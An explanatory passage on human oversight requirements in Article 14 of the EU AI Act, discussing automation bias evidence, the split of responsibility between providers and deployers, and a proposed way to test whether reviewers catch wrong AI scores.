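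The duty was postponed in 2026 and does not apply yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Some evidence from Allegheny County supports giving workers the power to override, since they used it more often when the flag was wrong. The evidence for relying on awareness is weaker. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on language models and still did considerably worse when given flawed advice. The training may have reduced the damage without preventing it, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group.

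Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specifically require independent information, a minimum time for each case or feedback on outcomes. Oversight is arguably ineffective without them, but the provider controls only some of these conditions, because the organisation using the system decides how many cases each reviewer handles and which records they can open. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier call this division of responsibility asymmetric.

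*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An organisation could test this directly by adapting the experiments: give its reviewers past cases with known outcomes, change some of the scores, and compare how often they override wrong and correct ones. If the two rates are the same, the reviewers aren't detecting errors, however often they disagree with the system. Telling an override rate of 43% from one of 30% would take about 210 decisions on wrong scores and 210 on correct ones, by the sample-size formula used earlier for unpaired comparisons. Reviewers may be more careful in a test than in their daily work, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

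Such a test covers only cases that somebody opens. Reviewers cannot override low scores on cases they never see, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to check a random sample of those cases.
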